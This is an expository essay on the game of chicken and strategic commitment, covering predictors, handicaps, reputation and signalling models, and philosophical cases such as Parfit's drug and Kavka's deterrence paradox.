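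Brams and Jordan disagree partly about what should count as a resolution. Brams keeps the omniscient player from losing by letting the contest continue after the first choice. If each player chooses only once, a player known to be a predictor can still do no better than swerve against a driver who goes straight, so Jordan has the stronger case for chicken as people usually define it.

### Predictability and stupidity

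The human who writes 9 reasons correctly from the kind of opponent he faces to how it will respond, and chooses the number that earns him most. Some readers in the LessWrong discussion objected that he must be a perfect predictor himself, since he correctly forecasts the agent's reply. Others answered that he knows only that the agent will foresee his number and respond to it. He can't reproduce the agent's reasoning, and he would do much worse at forecasting an opponent who predicted badly.

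If the case showed the value of stupidity, other unintelligent players should also do well against the same predictor.

| Who plays against the perfect predictor | Number | Predictor's best reply | Player gets | Predictor gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human who reasons about the predictor | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| A stone with "9" painted on it | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| A human who likes equal shares | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
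| A timid human | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| A device that picks truly at random | any from 0 to 10 | 5 or 6 | 1.4 or 0.9 on average | 2.7 on average |

The stone and the reasoner earn the same amount by making a high demand that the predictor can foresee, so the advantage doesn't require intelligence. A lack of intelligence isn't enough to produce it, since the random device is no cleverer than the stone and does worse than anyone else in the table. The demand must be high as well as predictable, because the predictor also foresees the timid human's demand of 2 and takes 8.

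The human in the number game chose 9 because he expected the agent to give way, and he would have chosen differently against an opponent he thought would insist on 5. A critic argued that the result is unsurprising because the game simply stipulates a stone with a 9 on it, but a stone would show 9 against any opponent.

His inability to simulate the agent still matters in one way, because it effectively lets him move first. He has to choose a number without seeing the agent's, and the agent then has to fit its number to his. If he could simulate the agent, each player could try to work out the other's number before choosing, and they might reason in circles like Schelling's truck drivers. But a human with the agent's full abilities could get the same advantage by deciding not to simulate it, because the agent would foresee that decision too.

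Readers also argued about whether the human had made a binding commitment. One held that he had only made a move and predicted the response. Another replied that, for a player facing a perfect predictor, working out his best choice is equivalent to committing himself, since both reduce the options the opponent thinks he might take. A third pointed out that the outcome would be the same if one player showed his number and left the room before the other wrote anything.

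The agent has to reply to a 9 in all three situations, but the human's position differs. A player who has left the room can no longer change his number, while the human in Slepnev's game can change his mind until he writes. If he learned at the last moment that the agent couldn't predict him, he could write 5. So his reasoning isn't a precommitment, although it has the same effect on this opponent. It also works on fewer opponents than a number already on the table, because only a good predictor will respond to a number that the human hasn't written yet.

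### Being known to be smart

In Brams's games, omniscience hurts a player when the opponent knows about it. Wei Dai's "Smart Losers" makes a similar point about ordinary intelligence, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Many players meet in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate get 2 each, and two who defect get 0 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −10. Players cooperate with anyone in good standing, and they lose their own good standing if others learn they defected against such a player. Only half the results become public, apparently at random.

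An ordinary player who defects gains 1 now but runs a 50% risk of losing 2 in every later round, so he cooperates if he cares enough about the future. A smart player can see a pattern in the apparent randomness, so he knows in advance which results will stay secret and defects in those rounds. If everyone knows who the smart players are, an ordinary player who cooperates with one gets 2 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −4. So ordinary players defect against all smart players, who then defect against them too.

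Suppose one player in ten is smart. Ordinary players then average 1.8 a round, because they cooperate with each other and get nothing from smart players. Smart players average about 0.1, because they seldom meet each other and, when they do, cooperate only if the result will be public.

A single player who was secretly smart would do better than anyone. If he met only ordinary players, he would get 2 in the public rounds and 3 in the secret ones, averaging 2.5. Dai acknowledged that the harm comes from a reputation for intelligence, but argued that people whose neighbours gossip could hide their intelligence only by acting stupid nearly all the time, which would lose them most of its benefits. However, they could still use their intelligence when nobody was watching, which is when Dai's smart players gain from it.

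Others shun the smart players because they can't credibly promise to cooperate when cheating is safe, whereas the predictor in chicken loses by being forced to give way. In the model, intelligence is useful only for finding safe chances to cheat, so the model can't show whether the harm from being shunned outweighs the benefits of intelligence elsewhere.

### Chicken between players who prove things

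*Modal Chicken*, a post by a newcomer to this kind of mathematics, replaces perfect prediction with proof. It defines four players, each a logical formula. Some of them decide what to do by looking for proofs about how the other player will behave. Their proofs can use the standard axioms of arithmetic or any of a series of stronger systems, each adding the axiom that the previous one is consistent.

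- SwerveBot always swerves.
- NerveBot never swerves.
- CarefulBot tries to swerve only if its opponent doesn't.
- AstuteBot goes straight if it can prove that the opponent would be able to prove this and would then swerve. Otherwise it swerves.

With the payoffs of the standard example, the post's results give the player named on the left the following.

| | vs SwerveBot | vs NerveBot | vs CarefulBot | vs AstuteBot |
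|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SwerveBot** | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **NerveBot** | +1 | −10 | +1 | +1 |
| **CarefulBot** | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **AstuteBot** | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

CarefulBot, which is close to a plain optimiser, loses to both a less able player and a more able one. NerveBot beats it without reasoning at all. AstuteBot, the most elaborate reasoner of the four, beats it by working out that CarefulBot will adjust, which is how the human beats the agent in the number game. So a player doesn't have to be less able than its opponent to exploit the opponent's readiness to adjust. AstuteBot still has to swerve for NerveBot, because NerveBot never adjusts.

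If each of the four players met every player once, including a copy of itself, AstuteBot would finish first with +1 and NerveBot last with −7. That order depends on who takes part, and NerveBot would do much better if it never met its copy. The proofs also need independent checking, since the post's author says at the end that all of it may be nonsense.

### What an invented case can establish

The number game is a counterexample to the claim that better prediction can never leave a player worse off, even if nobody ever plays it. In an invented case, we can also change one assumption and see whether the result still holds. This separates a predictor's ability from its reputation more cleanly than any experiment with people could.

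But whoever invents a case also decides what the players know. In the number game, the human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, and the rumour is true. The case can't show how often people who act on such rumours are right, how closely any real opponent resembles the agent, or how often real disputes have the payoffs of chicken.

Brams describes his results in *Superior Beings*, which contains the chapter on omniscience, as conceptual guides for thinking about religious and philosophical questions, and says they have no empirical support. In the preface to the second edition, Brams (2007) repeats that the book is not a scientific work that tests a theory. He doesn't expect anyone to test claims about God, but he thinks researchers can study predictability and power empirically in real-life games between people.

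## Equilibrium models: what the opponent must see and believe

In practice, an opponent may overlook a handicap (a loss of ability to perceive, reason or act), suspect a trick or misread what she sees. Economists have studied these possibilities with equilibrium models, which describe what rational players would do given their information. In these models, a handicapped driver's advantage comes from what his opponent believes about him, and an able driver who can create the same belief does at least as well as the handicapped one.

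### Noticing the handicap

Suppose that a driver's steering has jammed and that his opponent notices this with probability v. If she notices, she swerves and he gets +1. If she doesn't, her move depends on what she expects of an ordinary driver. The worst opponent for him is one who expects other drivers to give way and therefore goes straight. Against her, he can expect

v(+1) + (1 − v)(−10) = 11v − 10.

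With working steering, he would swerve for this opponent and get −1. So the jammed steering helps him only if 11v − 10 is greater than −1, that is, if v is above 9/11, or about 82%. If she notices 95% of the time, he expects +0.45. At 70%, he expects −2.3 and would do better with working steering.

This threshold is slightly lower than the 5/6 accuracy that a driver needs from a predictor before he should go straight. A mistaken predictor sometimes swerves when the driver does too, so a driver who swerves loses a little less than 1 on average. This opponent never swerves for an ordinary driver, so an ordinary driver who swerves loses the full 1.

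Other opponents are less dangerous to him.

| If she misses the handicap, she | Jammed steering pays | Working steering pays | Jammed steering is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes straight | 11v − 10 | −1 | v is above 9/11 |
| goes straight one time in ten | 1.1v − 0.1 | −0.1 | v is above 0 |
| swerves | +1 | +1 | never |

The handicap can gain him the most against an opponent who wouldn't otherwise yield, but she is also the most likely to kill him if she doesn't notice it. If the payoff for a crash is −C, the handicap helps him against her only if v, the probability that she notices it, is above (C − 1)/(C + 1). This threshold rises with C and is 99.8% when C is 1000.

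### Claiming a handicap

An opponent can also believe in a handicap that doesn't exist. A driver whose steering works can shout that the wheel has jammed. Suppose that a share q of drivers can't steer, that making the claim carries no penalty, and that the opponent knows q but can't check who is telling the truth. If every driver who can steer also makes the claim, she learns nothing from hearing it.

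Let q be 4%. The mixed equilibrium works as follows.

1. If the able drivers all swerved, only 4% of the drivers making the claim would go straight. By the 10% rule, the opponent would go straight at them.
2. If the able drivers all went straight, she would swerve.
3. If the able drivers go straight 6.25% of the time, the total chance of meeting a car that goes straight is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 0.10. She is then indifferent between her two moves.
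4. She goes straight one time in ten, which makes the able drivers indifferent too.

The drivers who can't steer always go straight, so their expected payoff is 1 − 11 × 0.1 = −0.1. The able drivers also expect −0.1, as they would in ordinary chicken. The game has two other equilibria when q is 4%, but only one equilibrium in total when q is above 10%.

| Share who can't steer | Able drivers | Opponent | An able driver gets | A driver who can't steer gets |
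|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | go straight 6.25% of the time | goes straight 10% of the time | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4% | always go straight | always swerves | +1 | +1 |
| 4% | always swerve | always goes straight | −1 | −10 |
| above 10% | always go straight | always swerves | +1 | +1 |

When q is above 10%, the opponent should swerve every time, whatever the able drivers do, even though most of the drivers she meets may be able to swerve. The able drivers can therefore safely go straight, benefiting from other people's jammed steering.

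A driver whose steering is really jammed never does better than one who only pretends, either in this table or in any equilibrium of this game. An able driver who claims his steering is jammed can always go straight and get the same payoff, or swerve if that would be better.

A real handicap is worth more than a pretended one only if it is easier to prove. Suppose the opponent can inspect the steering before the encounter. She always recognises a genuine fault, and she catches some of the pretenders. With q at 4%, if she catches more than 62.5% of the pretenders, more than 10% of the remaining drivers really can't steer, so she swerves for all of them. The driver with jammed steering then gets +1 every time, but a pretender gets it only if he isn't caught.

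### Reputations for toughness

Economists found a similar pattern of imitation when they studied firms that threaten price wars. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, started from a puzzle set by Reinhard Selten. A monopolist faces potential competitors one after another. If a competitor stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist gets more than 1. If it enters and the monopolist gives way, the competitor gets, say, 0.5 and the monopolist gets 0. If the monopolist starts a price war instead, the competitor gets −0.5 and the monopolist gets −1.

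Selten showed that if everyone is rational and knows the payoffs, the monopolist can't frighten off later competitors by fighting the first few. The monopolist won't fight the last competitor, because there is nobody left to frighten. It then has no reason to fight the second-to-last, because the last will enter anyway. The same argument applies all the way back to the first.

Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the monopolist is a tough type that gains by fighting. An ordinary monopolist then fights early competitors as a tough one would, so the competitors expect a fight and stay out. They stay out even if the chance of toughness is only one in a thousand, as long as more than ten encounters remain.

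Near the end, an ordinary monopolist imitates a tough one only some of the time. Suppose the monopolist has a 10% chance of being tough. The third-to-last competitor enters, and an ordinary monopolist fights it with probability 1/3. If they fight, the next competitor raises its estimate that the monopolist is tough from 10% to 25%, which leaves it indifferent between entering and staying out. The able drivers who go straight 6.25% of the time also leave their opponent indifferent between its two choices.

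The tough monopolist resembles the driver who doesn't mind crashing, since it can give way but prefers not to. Kreps and Wilson's final example is closer to the driver whose steering is jammed. A firm that sells a durable product often does better if its factory can't produce much, because customers then have less reason to wait for the price to fall. If customers can't observe its capacity, a firm with a large factory can pass for one with a small factory and get some of the same benefit.

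A competitor that knows the monopolist is ordinary may still stay out if it is unsure whether the other competitors know this, and so expects the monopolist to fight to impress them. *Predation, reputation, and entry deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), a companion article, presents formal models of this kind. The monopolist loses the benefit of its reputation only if its weakness is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

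Kreps and Wilson also considered a game of "chicken" in which the monopolist repeatedly meets a single competitor that may itself be tough. In each round, an ordinary player usually dares the other to continue and occasionally gives in. Suppose the monopolist gains 2 per unit of time when left alone and the competitor gains 2/3 when the monopolist gives way. If the monopolist has a 4% chance of being tough and the competitor has a 1% chance, their formulas give a 75% probability that the competitor gives in at once. If both chances are 4%, neither gives in at once, and an ordinary player on either side has an expected payoff of 0. So a reputation helps here only if it is stronger than the opponent's, allowing for the stakes.

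Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, applied this idea to two people dividing a sum of money. Each may be an obstinate type who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Rational bargainers imitate the obstinate type and wait for the other side to concede. The longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely he is to be genuinely obstinate. Eventually each side becomes certain that the other is genuinely obstinate, and by then any rational bargainer has given in.

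Suppose both sides are equally patient, obstinate people demand 60% of the money, and 4% of people are obstinate. A rational bargainer can expect the equivalent of 40% of the money paid at once. An obstinate one can expect about 39.7% by Abreu and Gul's formulas, slightly less because he keeps waiting even after it is certain that his opponent will never concede. They could have split the money equally at the start, so waiting costs each of them at least 10% of it.

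Obstinacy still helps if the opponent can't match it. Abreu and Gul show that as the chance that one bargainer is obstinate shrinks towards zero, while the chance that the other is obstinate stays fixed, the other can expect a share approaching the largest that any obstinate person in his position would demand. He can get this even if he is rational, by imitating an obstinate person. People do seem to imitate in this way. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer found that laboratory subjects copied obstinate types.

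### Moving first when the opponent may misread the move

A driver who goes straight before his opponent chooses has the same advantage as one who can't steer, as long as she sees what he has done. Bagwell (1995) reported in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight errors in observation eliminate the advantage of moving first. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) gives the payoffs for his example, in which two firms choose how much to produce. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

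| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader produces a moderate amount** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader produces a lot, the follower produces little, and the leader gets a payoff of 2. If they choose at the same time, the leader does better with a moderate amount whatever the follower does. The follower then also produces a moderate amount, and each gets 1.

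Now suppose that the follower misreads the leader's choice 1% of the time. If the leader always produced a lot, the follower would know this without looking, put any sign of moderate production down to error, and produce little regardless. But then the leader could switch to a moderate amount and get 3, so this can't be an equilibrium. If neither firm randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to produce a moderate amount. The leader then gets 1, the same as if it had not moved first.

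van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. If the leader may randomise, there is always an equilibrium close to the original outcome when the errors are rare. With a 1% error rate, Oechssler and Schlag's formulas give the following.

- The leader produces a lot 99% of the time.
- A follower who sees a lot being produced produces little.
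- A follower who sees moderate production can't tell whether the leader really chose it or she misread the choice, because both are equally likely. She produces little 49% of the time and a moderate amount 51% of the time.
- The leader averages 1.99, almost as much as with perfect observation.

The follower now has a reason to pay attention, because the leader occasionally does something else. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends part of this reply to games with more players. Except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation remains approximately an equilibrium outcome when the errors are small. Economists still disagree about which equilibrium to expect, and many of the learning processes that Oechssler and Schlag studied favour the one in which the leader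 gets 1.

This reply isn't needed for chicken, because the first mover is in a better position. In Bagwell's example, producing a lot is a mistake unless the follower responds to it, but in chicken the outcome the first mover wants is already an equilibrium when both drivers choose at once. If driver A moves first and driver B misreads his move 1% of the time, there are two equilibria in which neither driver randomises.

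- A goes straight, and B swerves whatever she thinks she sees. A gets +1.
- A swerves, and B goes straight whatever she thinks she sees. A gets −1.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which A almost always swerves and expects about −0.99. With perfect observation, B would swerve if she saw A going straight, so A could count on +1. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) gives the general result that a player who commits in full view of the other gets at least as much as in any equilibrium of the game where both choose at once. In chicken, noise removes this guarantee, but A's preferred outcome is still possible.

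The second equilibrium requires B to be almost certain in advance that A will swerve. She sees his car going straight, knows that her observations are 99% accurate, and still goes straight herself. By the 10% rule, this makes sense only if, before looking, she had put the chance of his going straight below about 1 in 900.

### Handicaps that nobody chose

Bagwell's argument works because the follower can predict the leader's choice and so learns nothing by observing it. But a driver doesn't choose a natural handicap, so his opponent can't predict it from his incentives. If 4% of drivers can't steer, watching his car helps her judge whether he is one of them, even if she sometimes misreads what it does. Bagwell's argument therefore doesn't apply to natural handicaps, unless they are so rare that she can practically rule them out.

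Suppose the opponent goes straight at any driver she believes can steer, and drivers who can steer swerve for her. She mistakes working steering for jammed steering, or the reverse, 1% of the time. When a driver's steering looks jammed to her, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it really is.

| Share who can't steer | Chance that an apparent handicap is real | Her best response |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80% | swerve |
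| 1% | 50% | swerve |
| 0.1% | 9% | go straight |
| 0.01% | 1% | go straight |

In the last two rows, most of the apparent handicaps are false alarms, so she goes straight even when she correctly sees that a driver can't steer, and they crash. The 9/11 rule assumed that she would swerve whenever she noticed the handicap, but if the handicap is rare enough, she swerves only if she can trust what she notices.

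The result is similar if observation is accurate but costly. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost of observing the leader's move can leave both players with the payoffs they would get if the follower couldn't observe it at all. The follower has no reason to pay to see a move she can predict. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, describes an exception. If the second player in a contest can choose how accurate a signal to buy, there is a mixed equilibrium in which moving first keeps its full value.

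With natural handicaps, an opponent can gain a good deal by looking. Suppose 4% of drivers can't steer and the rest will swerve. If she goes straight without looking, her expected payoff is 0.96 − 0.40 = 0.56. If she looks and swerves for the 4%, it is 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92, so she should look if looking itself takes less than 0.36 off her payoff. If only 0.1% can't steer, she gains just 0.009 by looking, and she wouldn't look if it took even 0.01 off her payoff.

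Bagwell's argument applies to a deliberate handicap, such as a driver disabling his own steering to gain an advantage, because it is a move in the game. If the opponent is certain that no driver would do this, she can dismiss any sign of it as an error and go straight. She would be less certain if a few drivers had genuine faults. Oechssler and Schlag mention a related 1996 result by Adolph, who found that the advantage of moving first returns if players also make mistakes in carrying out their strategies. This is probably for the same reason, since the follower can no longer be sure what the leader did.

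### How rational the opponent has to be

An opponent who can see that a car is out of control will swerve as long as she prefers losing face to dying. The models in this section assume more about her. In the example of the claimed handicap, she has to know what share of drivers can't steer and work out how often the others will bluff. If she believed every claim, she would always swerve, and everyone who made the claim would get +1. If she believed none and expected every driver to swerve, she would drive straight, and the drivers with jammed steering would get −10.

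In Kreps and Wilson's model, competitors know the exact chance that the monopolist is tough and update it by Bayes' rule after every fight. They also treat a single concession as final proof of weakness. Kreps and Wilson admit that this makes a reputation more valuable than it might otherwise be. Abreu and Gul also assume that the probability of each kind of obstinacy is common knowledge.

Bagwell's result requires a follower who trusts her reasoning about the leader completely and ignores contrary evidence. If she believed what she saw instead, the leader would regain the advantage. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that commitment also regains its value in models with less than fully rational players, such as those in which people make errors, but less often when they would lose more by them. In a laboratory test, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, experienced players didn't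 behave as Bagwell predicted. So a driver who moves first may be safer against an ordinary person than against a perfect reasoner who is certain that he will swerve.

Every model of reputation also depends on which rare types it includes. The able drivers had a reason to imitate the handicapped ones because the handicapped ones always went straight. If the handicapped drivers' wheels had jammed towards the side of the road, nobody would have wanted to be mistaken for them. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a modeller could get almost any result by choosing the small uncertainty cleverly, and they warned that game theory doesn't help to make that choice.

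## Making oneself less capable on purpose

A driver with a working car could get the same advantage as one whose steering has jammed by accident if he wrecked his own steering. Schelling argued in 1960 that it can be perfectly rational to wish for the power to suspend some of one's own rational abilities. People often have that power, because many of these abilities depend on things outside the head, such as a hearing aid, a reliable postal service or a sensible agent. A man who expects extortion could drug himself, move somewhere remote, get a court to impound his assets or break the hand he signs cheques with. Schelling also reported, admittedly at second hand, that patients in mental hospitals seem to cultivate a careless attitude to injury, which makes them harder to threaten and better at threatening others.

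Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, applied the idea to chicken in *On Escalation* (1965). His driver arrives drunk, wears dark glasses and throws the steering wheel out of the window. Kahn called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality". His definition, in a collection of his remarks from the Hudson Institute, covers any situation in which someone gains from irrational conduct or from the expectation of it. Kahn was interested in nuclear crises, which he saw as a "competition in risk-taking".

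The definition includes pretence, because an expectation can be false. An article in the New Statesman mentions two ways for a driver to seem irrational, feigning drunkenness and throwing out the steering wheel. The driver who feigns drunkenness keeps all his abilities and only has to be believed, while the one who throws out the wheel really can't steer.

### Parfit's drug

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, built a case on Schelling's argument to find out what it implies about rationality. It runs as follows.

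1. A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. He orders the owner to open a safe full of gold within five minutes, or he will start shooting the owner's children one by one.
2. Handing over the gold would be irrational. The family could give the police the make and number of the robber's car, so he might well kill them all before he left.
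3. Ignoring the threat would also be irrational, because the robber might kill one child to show that he meant it.
4. The owner has read Schelling, and he has a drug that makes a person very irrational for a short time. He drinks some before the robber can stop him.
5. Within seconds he is reeling about the room. "I love my children. So please kill them," he says. When the robber tortures him, he asks for more.
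6. No threat can now get the safe open, so the robber can only flee. He also has less reason to kill a man who is in no state to write down a number plate.

The owner might hurt himself or his children before the drug wears off. But he has no gun, and this risk is small compared with the risk that the robber will kill them all.

Parfit argues that on any plausible theory of rationality, taking the drug is rational but the owner's later behaviour is irrational, so it can be rational to cause oneself to act irrationally. He also rejects the idea that acting on a motive can't be irrational if it is rational to acquire the motive and irrational to get rid of it. The owner would be foolish to take an antidote while the robber was in the house, but begging someone to shoot one's children is still irrational. The owner can't avoid irrationality altogether, because refusing the drug would be irrational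 and taking it would make him act irrationally later.

Deliberate irrationality works better in this case than in chicken. For the tactic to work, the drugged owner can do almost anything except open the safe, whereas a drunk driver has to keep going straight. The robber is also free to leave. If he had taken a drug that would make him start shooting after five minutes, the owner's dose would not have saved anyone.

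### Whether carrying out the threat can be rational

Unlike the drugged owner, a driver who has merely decided to go straight can still reconsider. If the other car keeps coming, he must choose between −10 for going straight and −1 for swerving. Philosophers argued about this kind of choice in the 1970s and 1980s, usually with nuclear deterrence in mind.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that sees the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection against attack. The nation is confident that the threat will work, provided it really intends to retaliate. *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, a later book by Kavka, lists the conditions that make such a case paradoxical:

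- The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack.
- The intention would very likely prevent the attack.
- So much is at stake that a utilitarian would strongly favour having the intention.
- If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka concluded that forming the intention could be right even though acting on it would be wrong, and that a rational and morally good agent can't have such an intention. Similarly, a rational, self-interested driver knows that he would swerve at the last moment, so he can't sincerely intend not to. To get the benefit of the intention, he has to change either himself or his car.

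The philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view in a 1984 paper. Dworkin (1985) summarised the disagreement in *Nuclear Intentions*. Gauthier held that if it is rational to make a threat, carrying it out needs no separate justification. Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis treated making a threat and carrying it out as independent questions. Dworkin agreed with Gauthier that the two are connected, but he was concerned with whether a threat is legitimate.

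In *Devil's Bargains*, Lewis sided with Kavka, though he thought most of Gauthier's paper was right. Gauthier had written about rationality and Kavka mostly about morality, but Lewis argued that the difference doesn't matter if the ends are good and so urgent that pursuing them irrationally would be wrong.

Applied to chicken, Gauthier's and Kavka's views differ on what a driver should do when the threat fails. Suppose 100 drivers are known to be resolved to go straight, and 95 of their opponents swerve. The drivers average 0.95 − 0.50 = +0.45, compared with −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. On Gauthier's view, the five crashes belong to a plan that was worth adopting, and drivers who meant to back out could not have won the other 95 encounters. On Kavka's view, each of the five drivers gives up 9 by not swerving and gains nothing, because his resolve has already failed to move the opponent.

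Another of Parfit's cases supports Kavka's side. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he threatens to set it off unless the other works as his slave. The slave then makes himself into someone who always ignores threats and believes this is rational. The threats stop, as he expected. But one day the master forgets the change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The slave refuses, so the master sets off the bomb and both die.

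Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to acquire the belief but irrational to refuse the coconut, since refusing was disastrous for him and better for no one. A defender of Gauthier could reply that the slave accepted a small risk of this disaster in return for near-certain freedom, and that he would still be a slave if he were a man who would give way over a coconut. Parfit can accept most of this reply, since he grants that the man himself is not irrational and faults only the act. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to judge the act or the plan it came from.

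If Gauthier is right, a fully rational driver doesn't need a handicap. He could go straight out of consistency, and would only have to show his opponent that he is the kind of person who would. Updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy and keeps to it, leads to a similar conclusion. If Kavka is right, a rational driver has to handicap himself first.

But Gauthier's argument is about what a driver ought to do, and the oncoming driver needs to know what he will do. When he is seconds away from a fatal crash, he has a strong motive to find a flaw in the argument, so she would be rash to assume that he will act on it. She has much better evidence that he won't swerve if she sees his steering wheel lying in the road.

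### What each method removes

Kahn's driver uses three methods at once, and Schelling discusses a fourth, which is to let someone else do the driving.

| Method | What the driver loses | What he keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting drunk | judgement, and some sight and control | a working steering wheel | he may swerve |
| Dark glasses, or cutting off communication | information about the other side | judgement and steering | he still has to choose a move |
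| Throwing out the wheel | the ability to swerve | judgement and sight | he can't save himself if she doesn't yield |
| A hired driver with fixed orders | control over the move | all his own abilities | somebody may change the orders |

Getting drunk may be enough to make the opponent swerve, even though it doesn't commit the driver to going straight. Suppose a drunk driver goes straight one time in five, whatever the other car does. That is above the 10% threshold, so an opponent who knows it will swerve. But the drunk driver averages only +0.2, because he also swerves the other four times. A driver without a steering wheel gets +1 against the same opponent.

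**Blocking communication** protects a player from threats and offers. As Schelling put it, a racketeer can't sell protection if he can't find his customer at home. Schelling also imagined people who bargain by letter in a culture where certain words make an offer binding. Someone known to be out of reach has the advantage, because no letter can stop him from making his own binding offer. Dark glasses similarly protect a driver, because his opponent knows she can't frighten him with a gesture he won't see. But the glasses help only if he has already decided to go straight.

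The secret ballot takes away much less ability than dark glasses do. Voters keep their judgement and lose only the ability to prove how they voted. Without that proof, nobody gains by threatening them.

**Destroying the controls** removes a single action from a player's options. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the last clear chance, which concerns who was last able to prevent an accident. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop leaves that chance to the other driver. Businesses do the same with less danger when they put a time lock on a bank vault, or a sign on a truck saying the driver can't turn off the alarm. Schelling also cites Arthur Smithies on government agencies that deliberately spend their annual budget early, so that their request for more money is too urgent to refuse.

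A delegate can be as clever as his employer. Schelling's example is an American official who negotiates under a law that Congress can't change in time. The official can't concede more than the law allows, and the other side knows it. A delegate may also have different incentives from his employer's. An insurance company is more likely than a private motorist to go to court over an accident, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

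*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that in almost every game of the kind it studies, a player can gain by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from his own, as long as the opponent can observe those preferences. This is because a player who is already choosing his best action loses almost nothing by changing it slightly, but the opponent's reaction to the change can benefit him noticeably.

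Their proof covers games with a continuous range of actions, such as how much a firm produces. It doesn't carry over directly to chicken, which has only two moves. Suppose a driver who counts a crash as −10 sends a delegate who counts it as −5. The two equilibria in which one player goes straight and the other swerves stay the same. In the mixed equilibrium, the opponent now goes straight one time in five instead of one in ten, because that is the rate that makes the delegate indifferent between going straight and swerving. The driver's own expected payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.3. A slightly bolder delegate is therefore useless or harmful in this game. To be sure of making a well-informed opponent swerve, the driver needs a delegate who would rather crash than swerve.

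### Why it is hard to do well

Like any other precommitment, a deliberate handicap has to come before the opponent commits herself. If she has already thrown out her steering wheel, a driver who then throws out his own gets −10 instead of the −1 he would get by swerving. Schelling made the same point about threats. Being obstinate or out of reach helps only before the other side commits itself to a threat. Once it has, being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good.

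The handicap also has to be hard to undo. Schelling describes a man who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house worth $20,000. He makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. He can now truthfully say that a higher price would be a bad deal for him, so the seller seems to have no choice but to accept $16,000. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. The third party gets nothing from the bet if the house sells at that price, so he has a reason to agree. Schelling suggested that bets with many people would be harder to cancel. A drunk driver has a similar problem if he might sober up before the cars meet.

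The opponent must notice the handicap and believe in it. A deliberate handicap invites more suspicion than a natural one because its advantages are obvious. Parfit's robber might well think that the owner is acting, since a man faking madness could say the same things. The torture tests this, and the owner passes. In chicken, the opponent can test a driver conclusively only by going straight herself.

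She also has to remember what she has learned. The master on Parfit's island knew that the slave had changed, but he forgot, and they both died.

Choosing the right handicap takes a good deal of intelligence. Kahn's driver has to recognise that the game is chicken and not a race to a cliff edge. He has to judge whether his opponent is watching, whether she can still swerve, whether she is drunk herself and how she will respond. Parfit's owner weighs up the robber's motives, remembers a book on strategy and estimates the danger to his children, all within five minutes. Once he has handicapped himself, he can't correct a mistake. If the robber had brought a partner who could open the safe, the owner would have been too confused to respond. A person who reasoned badly to begin with would often choose the wrong handicap or mistime the right one.

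Some handicaps are almost impossible to give oneself. A driver who badly underestimates the danger will go straight, but a sensible driver can't adopt that belief just because it would be useful. Parfit describes a similar case, in which a man learns he is fatally ill and pays a hypnotist to convince him he is healthy. The hypnotist must also make him forget the arrangement, or he would know the belief was false. After such treatment, a driver would not know he had a handicap, so he would see no need to show it to anyone.

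### The cost in other encounters

A lasting handicap also affects the driver's encounters with people who don't give way. Suppose he permanently fixes his steering straight ahead, and a share r of the drivers he will meet are also certain to go straight. He crashes into those drivers, while the others see his car and swerve. If a win is worth 1 and a crash −10, he averages 1 − 11r per encounter.

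A driver who keeps his steering and always swerves gets 0 against responsive drivers, assuming they swerve too, and −1 against unresponsive ones, for an average payoff of −r. The 10% rule compares this average with that of the driver who gave up his steering, so the handicap helps only if fewer than one opponent in ten is unresponsive.

The limit changes somewhat if the responsive drivers would have treated him differently.

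| What responsive drivers do if his steering works | His average with working steering | The handicap pays if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| They swerve, and so does he | −r | 10% |
| They play the mixed equilibrium with him | −0.1 − 0.9r | 10.9% |
| They go straight, and he gives way | −1 | 18.2% |
| They already swerve for him, and he goes straight | 1 − 2r | never |

In each row he swerves for unresponsive drivers if he can. If 5% of drivers are unresponsive, the handicapped driver averages +0.45. At 20%, he averages −1.2, which is worse than any alternative in the table. Besides a rock, an unresponsive opponent may be a driver who is looking at her phone, or one who thinks his missing wheel is a trick and keeps going. The limit, like the threshold in the 10% rule, is much lower if a crash is worse.

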